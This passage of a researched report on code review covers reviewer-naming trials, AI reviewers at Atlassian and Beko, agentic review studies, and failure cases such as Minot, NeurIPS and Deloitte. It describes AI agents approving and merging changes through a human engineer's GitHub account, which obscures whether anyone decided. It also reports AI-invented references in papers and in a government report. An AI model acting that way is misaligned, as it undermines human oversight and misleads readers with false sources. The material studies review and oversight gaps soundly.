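Code authors at Meta sometimes ask a whole team for a review because they don't know who would be best or don't mind who does it. Each member can then assume that someone else will take it. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, tested a remedy in a randomised trial with 12,500 authors. In one half of the trial, when an author asked only a team, software also named one person, picked at random from the three reviewers whom Meta's recommendation system ranked highest. In the other half, the request went only to the team.

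Naming a person as reviewer cut the time in review by 11.6%. That time includes waiting for a reviewer and being under review, but not the author's revisions. The time reviewers spent looking at each change did not differ significantly (p = 0.37), so there was no sign that they rushed. Changes that already had a named reviewer took no longer than before, although one developer worried that the named reviewers would neglect other requests.

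Rigby and colleagues attribute the improvement to a weaker bystander effect. That is plausible, but naming someone also spares the team from working out who should do the review, and people may notice a personal request sooner than one addressed to a group. The recommendation system might also have found more suitable reviewers. An earlier trial in the same paper is some evidence against the last explanation. Meta switched to a recommendation system that was much better at predicting who would review a change, and this had no detectable effect on time in review. However, code authors picked a recommended reviewer for only about a fifth of changes in that trial.

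The system in the naming trial gave most weight to how long candidates had spent looking at the author's earlier changes and how many reviews they had been assigned. Having worked on the same files counted for only about 5%. For the refund change, it might have named Ines because she often reviews the author's work, even though Oskar wrote the old refund code. The system was not designed to find the person most likely to spot a defect, and the trial did not measure defects.

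### Group requests at Mozilla

In *Group versus Individual Review Requests*, Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues (2026) measured errors that escaped review in 66,318 changes to Mozilla's Firefox browser from roughly the two years before March 2025. Mozilla tracks regressions, which are faults that break something that used to work, and links them to the changes that caused them. In the study, 25.6% of the changes caused a regression.

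A third of the changes began with a request to a group only, and 63% with a request to individuals only. After adjustment for factors such as the size of the change, the team and the author's experience, the odds of a regression were 30% lower for group requests. If a change had a 28% chance of causing a regression after an individual request, it would have about a 21% chance after a group request. Approval also came about 3.5 hours sooner after group requests, but the type of request explained almost none of the variation in speed, and Kucera and colleagues call the difference negligible.

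Requests to a group and requests to reviewers picked by the author both led to an average of 1.16 completed reviews. Kucera and colleagues suggest that group members choose changes that suit their knowledge, interests and free time, whereas an author who picks a reviewer may choose badly. They did not test this explanation.

Code authors may also save individual requests for difficult changes. Senior Mozilla developers told the researchers that sometimes only one person is qualified to review a change. The statistical model included a change's length but had no direct measure of its difficulty, so group requests may have been linked to fewer regressions because the changes were easier. The number of regressions also depends on how many errors authors make as well as how many reviewers catch, and nobody randomly assigned changes to group or individual requests.

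### An extra reviewer for risky changes

Meta uses an AI model to estimate the chance that a change will cause an incident after release. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues report a five-week randomised trial on 15,794 changes that the model placed in the riskiest 5%. Half went through the usual review, while software named an additional reviewer for the other half. Authors who tried to merge a change without approval from that person or another highly recommended reviewer were prompted for a reason, but could still merge it.

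| Outcome | Difference with the extra reviewer and dialogue box |
|---|---|
| Reviewers' comments | +6.2% |
| Comments of at least 200 characters | +9% |
| People commenting | +5.6% |
| Time reviewers spent viewing the change | +1.0% |
| Changes that the author abandoned | +13.1% |
| Changes whose final version fell below the risk threshold | +9.6% |
| Time from first submission to closing | +0.45% |

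There was somewhat more discussion, but the extra reviewers seem to have added much less than a full second check. If a typical risky change had two commenters, a 5.6% rise in commenters would mean one more for every nine changes. Viewing time rose by just 1%. If this is the total for all reviewers, either many of the extra reviewers barely looked, or the original reviewers looked less because someone else had joined them. The second explanation would be social loafing, but the trial did not separate the two reviewers' viewing times.

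The trial also cannot separate the extra reviewer's effect from the dialogue box's, which may have made authors more cautious. The lower risk scores are a model's predictions, and Paraspatki and colleagues did not measure whether fewer incidents followed.

Engineers complained that the software often recommended the wrong person. In a second trial, on 5,372 changes, Paraspatki and colleagues tried a new recommendation system that gave more weight to how much candidates had commented. The reviewers it recommended wrote 9.9% more comments and approved 7.8% more changes than those recommended by the old system. Total viewing time rose by 10.8%, but the total number of comments did not change significantly. The choice of reviewer therefore seems to affect how much the recommended person does, though again the trial did not count missed errors.

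### How the results from Meta and Mozilla fit together

Meta's first trial seems to support naming a reviewer and Mozilla's data seem to support asking a group, but Meta measured how quickly a review got done, while Mozilla counted the faults that appeared afterwards. Naming a person could speed up reviews even if people who volunteer are better at finding errors.

When an author at Mozilla requests review from a group, usually one member takes the change and reviews it alone. Some teams then delete the group request so that nobody else spends time on it. Diffusion of responsibility can delay someone from taking the review, but once they have, they have no more reason to rely on a colleague than a reviewer chosen by the author would.

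Meta kept the team on the request, so a colleague with free time could still respond first, but one person had a particular reason to act. Kucera and colleagues describe research on queues that helps explain why this might work well. A shared queue should be faster in theory because each task goes to whoever is free, but individual queues often move faster in practice because people feel more responsible for their own tasks. The two effects may cancel out at Mozilla, while Meta's arrangement could gain from both.

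The trial on risky changes comes closest of the three to redundant checking, because it added a person to reviews that would have happened anyway. It suggests that a second named reviewer contributes something, but probably less than a reviewer working alone. Meta's trials are better evidence of cause and effect than Mozilla's data, but only Mozilla's study counted errors that escaped review. None of this work establishes that a named reviewer finds more errors.

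### Human comments at Atlassian and Beko

The software company Atlassian introduced an AI reviewer based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared 43,633 pull requests that the AI had commented on with 42,981 that it had not, all from January to July 2025. People wrote an average of 2.87 comments per pull request in the first group, 36% fewer than the 4.45 in the second. The median time from opening a pull request to merging it was 14.4 hours with AI comments and 20.7 hours without.

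The tool posted only comments that passed two automatic filters, so whether a pull request got AI comments depended on its content rather than on random assignment. This could bias the comparison in either direction. Long changes give both people and the AI more to comment on, which would hide part of any fall in human comments. But the tool may have posted few comments on changes that depended on context it lacked, and people may discuss those changes most, which would exaggerate any fall. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues do not report adjusting for the size of the change or for whether an AI wrote it.

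To avoid comparing one kind of pull request with another, they also ran an interrupted time series analysis. It tracked the weekly average number of human comments per pull request across the company's repositories (the stores in which teams keep their code) for a year before the tool's wide release and about six months after. The average fell significantly after the release (p = 0.013). But the analysis had no comparison group of teams without the tool, so another change at about the same time, such as programmers using AI to write more of their code, could have caused the fall. It also used a single variable for before and after, so a gradual decline that began before the release could look like an effect of the tool.

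An earlier study, *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024), found a much smaller drop. It examined 4,335 pull requests at Beko, a home appliance maker, before and after the company introduced a reviewer based on GPT-4. Across three software projects, human comments fell from 0.31 to 0.28 per pull request, a difference that could be due to chance.

| Project | Human comments before | Human comments after | Average time to close before | Average time to close after |
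|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min |
| All | 0.31 | 0.28 | 5 h 52 min | 8 h 20 min |

The overall average hides large changes in opposite directions. Human comments doubled in the first project and fell by almost four fifths in the second, where pull requests also closed in half the time. The second project's results could reflect either saved labour or less careful checking. The projects differed in many ways, and much of the data from after the AI reviewer's introduction came from the summer, when developers were on holiday.

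Human reviewers at Beko had been writing only about one comment for every three pull requests, so the AI had few human comments to replace. The AI also averaged 3.65 comments per pull request, compared with 2.1 at Atlassian, and Beko eventually required authors to record how they had dealt with each one. That may help explain why reviews took longer at Beko.

Neither company's study measured errors that got past review. At Beko, 14 of the 22 developers who answered a survey thought the tool had slightly improved the code. One worried that reviewers would overlook a problem because they assumed the bot would have flagged it. Oskar made this mistake when he took the lack of AI comments on the refund rule as a sign that nothing was wrong with it.

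### When an AI agent comments first

In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), Zhong, Noei and colleagues studied 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects, covering May 2022 to February 2026. They separated simpler language-model reviewers from AI agents, which can look through a project's code and run tools before commenting. They grouped the pull requests by the order in which people and machines took part.

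In 75% to 95% of reviews that an agent opened or in which several agents took part, an agent posted a summary of the change and a person replied with one short comment. In one case, the person wrote "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change.

A short reply doesn't show whether the person read the code. People also wrote short reviews without AI, and in one group of projects, 61% of human-only reviews ended after two turns. When a person commented first and a language model joined later, people wrote a median of four comments, compared with two in human-only reviews. Perhaps people discuss a change more when they form their own view before an AI comments. But difficult changes may lead people to start a discussion whether or not an AI joins it.

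Agent-led reviews were often faster, although the measure of speed exaggerates the difference. Zhong and colleagues divided the days from opening to decision by the number of lines in the change. A 1,000-line change that waits two days therefore counts as faster than a 100-line change that waits one day, and reviews with agents tended to involve larger changes. But not all of the difference is an artefact, because in most projects agent-led reviews were also less likely to take more than two days, a measure that does not depend on size.

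Zhong and colleagues looked for warning signs of poor review, known as review smells. They found at least one in 69% to 76% of human-only reviews and in 78% to 94% of reviews that involved AI. Most of the gap came from one sign, the same reviewer checking at least half of an author's changes. An AI reviewer that comments on every change will always meet this definition. Relying on one AI could create a blind spot across a whole project, but the higher count does not show that any particular review was worse. Another sign, lack of review, does not apply when an AI was the only reviewer, so the count can miss changes that no person checked.

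The study reports associations, which may partly reflect that projects used AI more for some kinds of change than for others. It measured the review process but did not count the defects that got through review.

### More code for each reviewer

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. The amount of code grew while human review comments per line fell. The rate was far lower for automated accounts.

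Comments per line can fall even if reviewers write the same number of comments. A reviewer who leaves three comments on each change makes 30 comments per thousand lines if the changes are 100 lines long, but 10 if they are 300 lines long. AI may also write longer code for the same task. But if longer changes contain more errors, the same reviewing effort will miss more errors. This would be a problem of overload rather than social loafing, and naming an owner would help only if the owner had enough time.

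The figures for comments per line fit what some people at AI companies say about their own work, although these figures don't show how many errors got past review. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who said he barely looks at raw code any more. They also cite Anthropic's report that its AI led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, meaning that the AI completed most of a task while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can meet that definition without understanding what they approve.

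An AI reviewer may increase the amount of code that people have to review. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) used GitHub's release of its Copilot reviewer in February 2025 as a natural experiment, in which an outside event creates groups to compare. They compared the change over time in projects that adopted the reviewer with the change in other projects, a method called difference-in-differences.

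Pull requests rose sharply after adoption, and so did the workload of maintainers, who decide what goes into a project. Later, people submitted fewer pull requests, but automated accounts kept submitting more. Projects reviewed human submissions faster than before and automated ones more slowly. Most of the automated accounts were simple programs that follow fixed rules, not AI agents.

Xu and colleagues also found that people's pull requests became smaller, while those from automated accounts became larger. If the same thing happened at Atlassian, human comments per pull request could have fallen just because each pull request contained less to discuss.

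GitHub chose the release date, so a project's own circumstances are less likely to explain the timing. But projects that adopted the reviewer may have differed from those that did not, and AI tools for writing code were spreading during the same period. The main outcomes were the number and size of pull requests and how quickly projects dealt with them, none of which measures how many errors got through review.

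In the Copilot study, Xu and colleagues describe a shift of "evaluative authority" from human peers to an algorithm, but a human maintainer still makes the final decision and may base it on the AI's short report. The records would name the maintainer as the approver even if the judgment was largely the AI's. This makes it unclear who owns the decision, a problem Ye also describes in academic peer review.

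### The case that fewer comments mean saved labour

Review comments are useful, but they also take work. A reviewer has to write each one, the author has to read it and perhaps change the code, and someone may have to look at the new version. If the AI points out a misleading name within a minute and the author fixes it before a human reviewer opens the change, the reviewer has one less comment to write and the code is just as good. The missing comment doesn't mean the code received less scrutiny.

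If the AI caused the whole difference at Atlassian, people wrote about 69,000 fewer comments on the 43,633 pull requests. Assuming a modest three minutes per comment, that would have saved reviewers about 3,400 hours in roughly half a year, and authors would have saved time as well. The AI's comments were also useful. In the most recent week that Tantithamthavorn and colleagues examined, 38.7% of them led the author to change the lines in question, compared with 44.5% of human comments.

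Reviewers can spend the time they save on matters that the AI handles badly, such as whether a change follows the company's refund rule. When AI helps programmers write more code than their colleagues can read, requiring as much discussion as before makes changes wait longer or leads tired reviewers to approve them unread. Reviewers may have time for the difficult changes only if they read the obvious ones quickly.

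Defenders of AI review can also point out that the number of comments was never a good measure of care. None of these studies found an increase in escaped errors. Someone who interprets the fall in comments as loafing assumes that the missing comments would have caught something important.

This is a strong reason not to treat fewer comments as proof of harm, but it does not show that reviewers were just as effective. None of the studies measured whether more errors escaped review, so the lack of a reported increase is not reassuring.

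One of Atlassian's own results also makes simple replacement less likely. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues ran the AI reviewer on code from 1,468 earlier pull requests and compared its comments with the human ones. At least one AI comment made a similar point to a human comment, in roughly the same place, in only 7% of the pull requests. If the AI seldom makes the points that people would have made, then making them first probably doesn't explain most of a 36% drop in human comments.

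The saved-labour view can still be defended against this result. Another AI model judged whether two comments were similar, and it may have been too strict. The researchers had also excluded human remarks such as "looks good to me" from the comparison, and those may be the comments that people stopped writing. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues argue that the AI's comments are still valuable because people and AI may focus on different things. That argument supports adding an AI reviewer to existing human review rather than having people do less.

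### Telling saved labour from lost attention

Companies could ask reviewers about the code they approved. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which an independent auditor selects a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without having an AI generate the answers. If they can't, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until they understand it. The auditor could check a random sample. If the people responsible for a quarter of all work could not explain it, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one case. If the failure rate were 5%, it would take 90 audits for the same chance.

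The saved-labour view would gain support if reviewers wrote fewer comments but could still explain why each change was correct. However, the proposal is untested, as are Ye's checkpoints, and people can understand a change well and still miss an error in it.

Counting the errors that get past review would be more direct, and existing methods could do it. A company could give authors the AI's comments on every change but show them to reviewers for only a random half of the changes, then count regressions as Mozilla does, separately for each error type. Because authors in both halves would have the same chance to fix what the AI found, a difference in regressions would show how seeing the comments affects reviewers.

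At Mozilla's regression rate of 25.6%, a trial with about 15,300 changes would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of two percentage points, assuming the changes are independent. Meta's trial on risky changes included slightly more than that in five weeks. Detecting a rise in rarer, more serious failures would require a much larger trial.

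## Case reports of errors that passed every checker

After a serious failure, investigators can ask reviewers what they thought their colleagues had checked, which review logs rarely record.

### Warheads on the wrong missiles

In August 2007, a US Air Force bomber carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana without anyone realising. The Air Force was removing the warheads from old cruise missiles at Minot and flying the missiles to Barksdale on pylons, racks that each hold six missiles. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains that staff at Minot swapped one pylon in the plan for another but did not update the documents that crews used daily. The crews therefore collected a pylon that still had its warheads.

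Missiles with and without warheads look the same from the outside, so four groups had to check them before take-off. The table combines the board's account with *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*, from DVIDS, the US military's news service.

| Who | Required check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout crew, which opens the storage building | Every weapon inside, before any other work | Did not check all the pylons |
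| Convoy crew | The payload, before towing | Did not inspect the missiles |
| Crew chief | The payload, before accepting the load | Did not follow the procedure |
| Aircrew | Every missile on both pylons | Navigator checked only the harmless pylon |
| Convoy crew at Barksdale | The payload, after the flight | Found the warheads |

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008) reports that nobody noticed the warheads were missing for more than 36 hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* adds that they sat unnoticed on the bomber at Barksdale for nine of those hours.

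This looks more like a skipped procedure than diffusion of responsibility. The board suggests the crews may have skipped the checks because they believed no nuclear weapons were involved. It does not report that any crew relied on another's check. Some other crews it questioned did not think an instruction to "verify" the payload required them to look at it. If four crews each independently skipped one check in ten, all four would skip the same load only once in 10,000 loads. Either the crews skipped checks much more often than one time in ten, or they had a shared reason to skip them, such as the belief that the missiles were harmless.

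Diffusion may still have contributed. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, but the convoy crew was already hooking up the trailer before it was finished. The board also found confusion about who was responsible for moving weapons outside the storage area. Crews once had to sign for each missile by serial number at every handover, but the Air Force had dropped this rule for bomber weapons. After that, nobody was clearly responsible for preventing a mix-up between live and harmless missiles on the way to the aircraft.

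The Air Force removed seven leaders from their posts and temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear duties. The board recommended bringing back signed handovers, requiring the wing commander to approve each movement, and storing nuclear missiles separately. By February 2008, the Air Force had completed nearly a quarter of the 132 recommendations from three investigations.

### Invented references at NeurIPS

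At least three reviewers assess each paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text, ran its reference checker on papers accepted for the 2025 conference. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues report at least 100 references that an AI appeared to have invented. The Decoder reports in *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* that these references appeared in 51 of the 4,841 papers scanned, about 1%. Fortune (2026) counted at least 53 papers.

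Neither GPTZero's finding nor the press coverage shows what the reviewers thought their colleagues had checked. Each reviewer may have left checking the references to the other two, or assumed that authors cite real works. A reviewer working alone might not have looked up dozens of references either.

The evidence that reviewers were overloaded is somewhat better. According to The Decoder, submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, although the number of reviewers may also have grown. Checking that references exist is also a different job from judging a paper's argument, and no single reviewer of each paper seems to have been responsible for it. Telling all three reviewers to watch for invented references would still not make any one of them responsible for checking.

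In 2026, ACL, a computational linguistics conference, decided to reject papers with invented references before full review and stated that authors are responsible for the accuracy of their manuscripts. But the authors are also the people who included these references, so the conference still needs someone else to check for them.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In July 2025, Deloitte gave Australia's employment department a report on the system for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations. In a letter that the Department of Finance later released, the firm said that staff had used AI at the end of the project to complete and format references and to shorten a summary of a court case. Staff reviewed the results and corrected some errors, but not all.

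Emails from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that an official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" three days before delivery, including broken links in 11 footnotes. Eight of the links contained a stray space, and three led to missing pages.

In August, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, alerted the media (Fortune, 2025). A journalist then told the department that two books the report cited did not exist. Deloitte replied that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the journalist pointed out that the report also quoted a judge, citing paragraphs that are not in the court order.

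The official had tested whether links worked, and Deloitte's staff had reviewed what the AI produced. But nobody seems to have made sure that every cited work existed and supported the report's claims. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations wrote afterwards that it had expected "the highest level of quality assurance" from Deloitte, so it was relying on the firm. The released letters and emails contain no evidence that Deloitte's staff were relying on the department.

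There is stronger evidence that a procedure was skipped. In an October letter, Deloitte's chief executive apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). That is hard to reconcile with the firm's earlier letter, in which it described a review that followed its policies but missed some errors. Neither letter identifies the person who should have checked the references.

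The department asked Deloitte to return its final payment of A$97,587, and the firm agreed to a partial refund. Deloitte had the whole report reviewed again under its Chief Risk Officer and sent a corrected version in September. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) needed further corrections in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the government was reconsidering Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers. ANU Cybernetics reports that the department now has rules on suppliers' use of AI, but does not link those rules to this case.

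The department also checked the references one by one. It marked two footnotes as accurate even though they cite what appears to be the same text by the same author, once as a book chapter and once as a journal article. At least one of the citations is probably wrong, so even this check seems to have missed an error.

### A bug that people and AI both missed

In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code, its AI coding tool, to save money for users who returned to a session after more than an hour. The tool was supposed to delete the AI's old reasoning once, but a bug caused it to keep deleting reasoning for the rest of the session, which made the AI forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* acknowledges that the bug got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and employees' own use of the product.

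The bug came from an interaction between three parts of the system and appeared only in sessions that had been idle. This seems like a shared blind spot, because even a careful reviewer who looked only at the changed code could have missed it. Anthropic does not describe what the reviewers expected of one another, so diffusion of responsibility remains possible.

Anthropic later ran its AI reviewer on the faulty change again. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given access to the other code it needed, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. The company decided to give its AI reviewer access to more code and to have more employees use the same version as customers. The test covered only one change, which Anthropic already knew was faulty, and the company did not report how many false alarms the new arrangement would raise.

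### What one approval can stand for

At Minot, investigators could identify who had failed to check. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a company whose records cannot show whether a person decided to approve a change. The company, Bashi AI, is a London start-up that makes software for credit funds. It had three engineers, including Manji, the technical lead. Manji ran many AI coding agents at once, mostly through a personal GitHub account that the agents could use to approve and merge changes.

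From 3 to 16 October 2026, the company merged 263 changes into its main code, excluding routine bot updates. All had a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's, but 71 (27%) relied only on an approval that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. An agent had also helped write at least 57 of those 71. Manji had made some of the approval decisions personally and left others to the agents without recording which, so a person may have reviewed some of the 71 changes.

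The other 192 merges relied on approvals from the two engineers' accounts, but an approval did not always mean that a person had read the code either. One engineer had agents read each change, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings against real data or results and decided whether to approve. GitHub recorded the agents' reading and the engineer's check and decision as a single approval. The two engineers rated the statement that they had read and understood every changed line 3 and 4 out of 5.

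On 14 October, one engineer approved eight linked changes within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. The engineer may have studied the changes beforehand, but AI agents can draft reviews of that length, so the reviews are weak evidence of how carefully anyone read the changes.

Between 28 September and 16 October, the repository recorded 360 approvals from accounts other than the author's, 259 from the engineers' accounts and 101 from Manji's. Reviewers requested changes on 18 of the 344 pull requests merged in that period (5.2%), compared with 12 of 442 earlier (2.7%). Reviewers may have been reading more closely, or the code may have had more problems. The change-request counts exclude pull requests that were never merged because of a reviewer's objections.

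Both engineers said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code in front of them. One found a test that failed in three of five runs but had passed by luck in the automatic run. The other mentioned trying boundary values, and said review added little when they read the change on its own, "like a model would". In the refund case, none of the checkers used the relevant outside information, which was the finance rule.

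The engineer who found the unreliable test also approved two changes on the condition that someone fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and the company merged the changes without the fix. Manji concludes that reviewers should put such conditions in a request for changes, which blocks the merge.

The study did not count missed defects, so it does not show that the agents' approvals let more errors through. It also covers one small company, and Manji manages both engineers who answered the questions. Manji planned to give agents their own accounts and to count only people's approvals, but had not done so three days after the study period ended.

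### Hindsight and the errors that checkers caught

A case report can show how an error got through and which type of error nobody was checking for. A manager who reads about the Deloitte case can ask who at their own company checks that cited works exist, even without knowing how common the problem is.

Case reports seldom show how common diffusion of responsibility is, because errors that are caught in time are less likely to be reported. For example, if the crew chief at Minot had found the warheads before take-off, the Senate would probably not have held a hearing.

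The NeurIPS finding comes closest to a rate, because GPTZero scanned nearly all the accepted papers. But it doesn't show what share of papers with invented references the reviewers caught. That share would be 0% if they caught none, and about 90% if they caught 450, ignoring any rejected papers in which the references went unnoticed.

It is also hard to tell from a case whether one diligent checker would have done better than several. At Minot, one crew that followed the procedure would almost certainly have found the warheads, because the crew at Barksdale did. But a crew that knew nobody else would check might still have believed the missiles were harmless and skipped the inspection.

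Knowing the outcome makes warnings look clearer than they were. The broken links in Deloitte's report now look like signs of invented sources, but most had only a stray space, and web pages often move. A fairer test would give the same footnotes to officials who had not heard about the case and count how many looked further.

Organisations also have an interest in how they explain a failure. The Air Force blamed a breakdown in leadership and discipline among a small group of airmen, while the Defense Science Board blamed problems that had developed over more than a decade. Senator John Warner noted in a statement to the Senate hearing that the Air Force's description of the incident as isolated seemed at odds with findings of a long decline in discipline. If a few careless people caused the failure, replacing them might be enough, but if the shortcuts had become normal, their replacements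 would probably learn them too.

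## Experiments on giving each reviewer different errors to find

If NeurIPS had asked one reviewer of each paper to check the references and the other two to concentrate on the argument, someone would probably have looked up the invented references. Software researchers began testing in the 1990s whether a team catches more errors when its members look for different things.

### One class of error per reviewer

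In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) studied how people check requirements documents, which describe what a planned program must do. Forty-eight graduate students worked in teams of three. Each student read a document alone for up to two hours, and then the team met to compile a single list of errors. One document described a water level monitor for a steam plant and had 42 known errors. The other described a car's cruise control and had 26. The researchers planted none of these errors.

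Each team used one of three methods. In general reading, all three members looked for every kind of error, with only a list of error categories as a guide. In checklist reading, all three had the same set of detailed questions. In fault-specific reading, each member followed a different step-by-step procedure, one for finding inconsistent data types, one for incorrect functions, and one for missing or ambiguous functions.

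In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. The table shows the average share of the known errors that appeared on a team's final list.

| | General reading | Checklist | Fault-specific reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level monitor | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
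| Professionals, water level monitor | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Fault-specific reading had the highest detection rate in all four rows. Averaged over both documents, students using it found 51% of errors, compared with 35% for the other two methods combined, and professionals found 38%, compared with 21%. The result for professionals is less certain than it looks, because each figure in the last two rows is an average of only two teams.

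Other researchers had less success. Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio used the original materials in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* and found no advantage for fault-specific reading. *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) describes two more replications. One, with 24 participants in Linköping, also found no advantage over a checklist. The other, with 50 participants at Strathclyde, found an advantage for the cruise control document but not for the water level monitor.

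In 1999, Hayes combined all five experiments in a meta-analysis and found that their results differed too much to be estimates of a single effect. To explain the differences, he suggested that the American participants knew the documents' formal notation better, and that cruise control was more common in American cars. He could not test either idea with the data. Both clear successes came from the researchers who had developed the method. They may have taught it better than anyone else could, or their expectations may have influenced the results.

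### Reading as a user, designer or tester

Perspective-based reading divides the work by point of view instead of by class of error. While reading the document, one reviewer takes the role of a future user and has to write out how someone would use the program. Another, as the designer, has to sketch its structure, and a third, as the tester, has to prepare test cases. In the refund case, a reviewer who had to write tests for the refund limit might have thought to try two partial refunds in a row.

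Regnell and colleagues list three early experiments, at NASA, Kaiserslautern and Maryland, in which reviewers assigned a perspective generally found more errors than reviewers with no set method. But a reviewer could do better just because preparing test cases forces them to read closely. The case for using several perspectives depends on each one revealing different errors.

Regnell and colleagues tested that assumption with 30 students, who read a document about either a cash machine or a parking garage. Five students took each perspective on each document. Students using the three perspectives did not differ significantly in how many errors they found, how quickly they found them, or which ones they found. The two documents contained 59 known errors. Readers from all three perspectives found 20 of them, readers from only one perspective found 8, and nobody found 11.

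The published counts also imply that a team of three with one randomly chosen reader from each perspective would have found 49.4% of the errors on average, compared with 48.6% for three randomly chosen readers who shared a perspective. On these figures, mixing perspectives added almost nothing. But the experiment had only five readers per perspective on each document, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. Regnell and colleagues ran a simulation to show that their sample was large enough, although the simulation assumed ten readers per perspective on each document.

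A larger experiment with professionals had a better result. In *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999) asked 60 developers at Bosch Telecom to look for errors in program code, most of them planted by a colleague. Every developer read one piece of code with a checklist and another from the perspective of either a tester or a code analyst, and about half used the checklist first. The researchers then put the developers into pairs. Pairs found more distinct errors when one member had read as a tester and the other as a code analyst than when both had used the checklist, and they spent less time on each error found.

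*What do we know about perspective-based reading?* (Ciolkowski, 2009) combined the available experiments on teams and found no clear benefit overall. For requirements documents, teams with different perspectives did better than teams with no set method but worse than teams with checklists. Ciolkowski also found strong signs of researcher bias. The Bosch result could still hold for code, which is closer to what Ines and Oskar review, but it comes from one company.

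### Seniors and managers in an audit

Reviewers may find different errors without anyone telling them to. In a 1994 experiment, Robert Ramsay found that audit managers were better at spotting conceptual errors, such as an unsuitable test, while seniors, who are less experienced auditors, were better at spotting mechanical errors, such as a figure that doesn't match its source.

This is a good reason to have both of them read the working papers, but not necessarily to have each look only for the errors they are best at. A manager may notice that some figures look wrong and realise from them that a test was unsuitable, and a manager told to leave the figures to the senior might not look at them. However, the restriction could help by giving the manager more time to think about the test. An experiment can settle this only by randomly assigning auditors of the same rank to restricted and unrestricted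 reviews.

### What people and AI reviewers comment on

AI and human reviewers also seem to divide the work without being told to. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, classified 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' opening comments either suggested an improvement to the code or pointed out a defect. People also suggested many improvements, but 31% of their comments on human-written code were questions about what the code was for or why the author had written it that way. Another 4% to 6% explained a convention or pointed the author to an example elsewhere in the project.

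However, AI reviewers differ in what they comment on. Defects accounted for 99% of the comments from Cursor but only 20% of those from Claude Code. A company that wants its AI reviewer to complement its engineers therefore cannot assume that every tool will be suitable.

To measure how much AI and human reviews overlap, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, had GPT-4 Turbo review code that people had already reviewed. The AI made only about 10% of the 447 relevant points that the people had raised. It also made 1,189 other comments. The researchers judged about 40% of a sample of these to be meaningful. If that rate held for all of them, the AI made roughly 475 valid points that the human reviewers had not made. The AI reviewer at Atlassian also made few of the points that people had made.

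GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and a current one might match more of the human comments. Crupi and colleagues found that the type of problem a person raised made no difference to whether the AI raised it too, so the low overlap doesn't mean that the AI and the people specialised in different types of problem.

### Why comments do not measure detection

Neither study had a count of the errors that were there to find, so neither could calculate a detection rate. Suppose a set of changes contains 90 missing values and 10 violations of the refund rule, and a reviewer finds half of each. Nine out of ten of the reviewer's comments will be about missing values, so the reviewer will look like a specialist in missing values despite being equally good at finding both kinds of error.

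The small share of human comments labelled as defects may also understate how many defects people notice, because people who suspect an error often put it as a question. If Oskar had asked "Why does this use the full price of the order?", his comment would probably have counted as a request for understanding, even though it could have led the author to the error.

Whether code authors accept a suggestion is no better a measure. Zhong and colleagues found that authors adopted 56.5% of the specific code changes that people suggested and 16.6% of those that AI reviewers suggested. But AI reviewers made more than three times as many suggestions, so the number adopted was similar, about 14,500 from people and 14,600 from AI. An author may also reject a correct suggestion or accept a pointless one.

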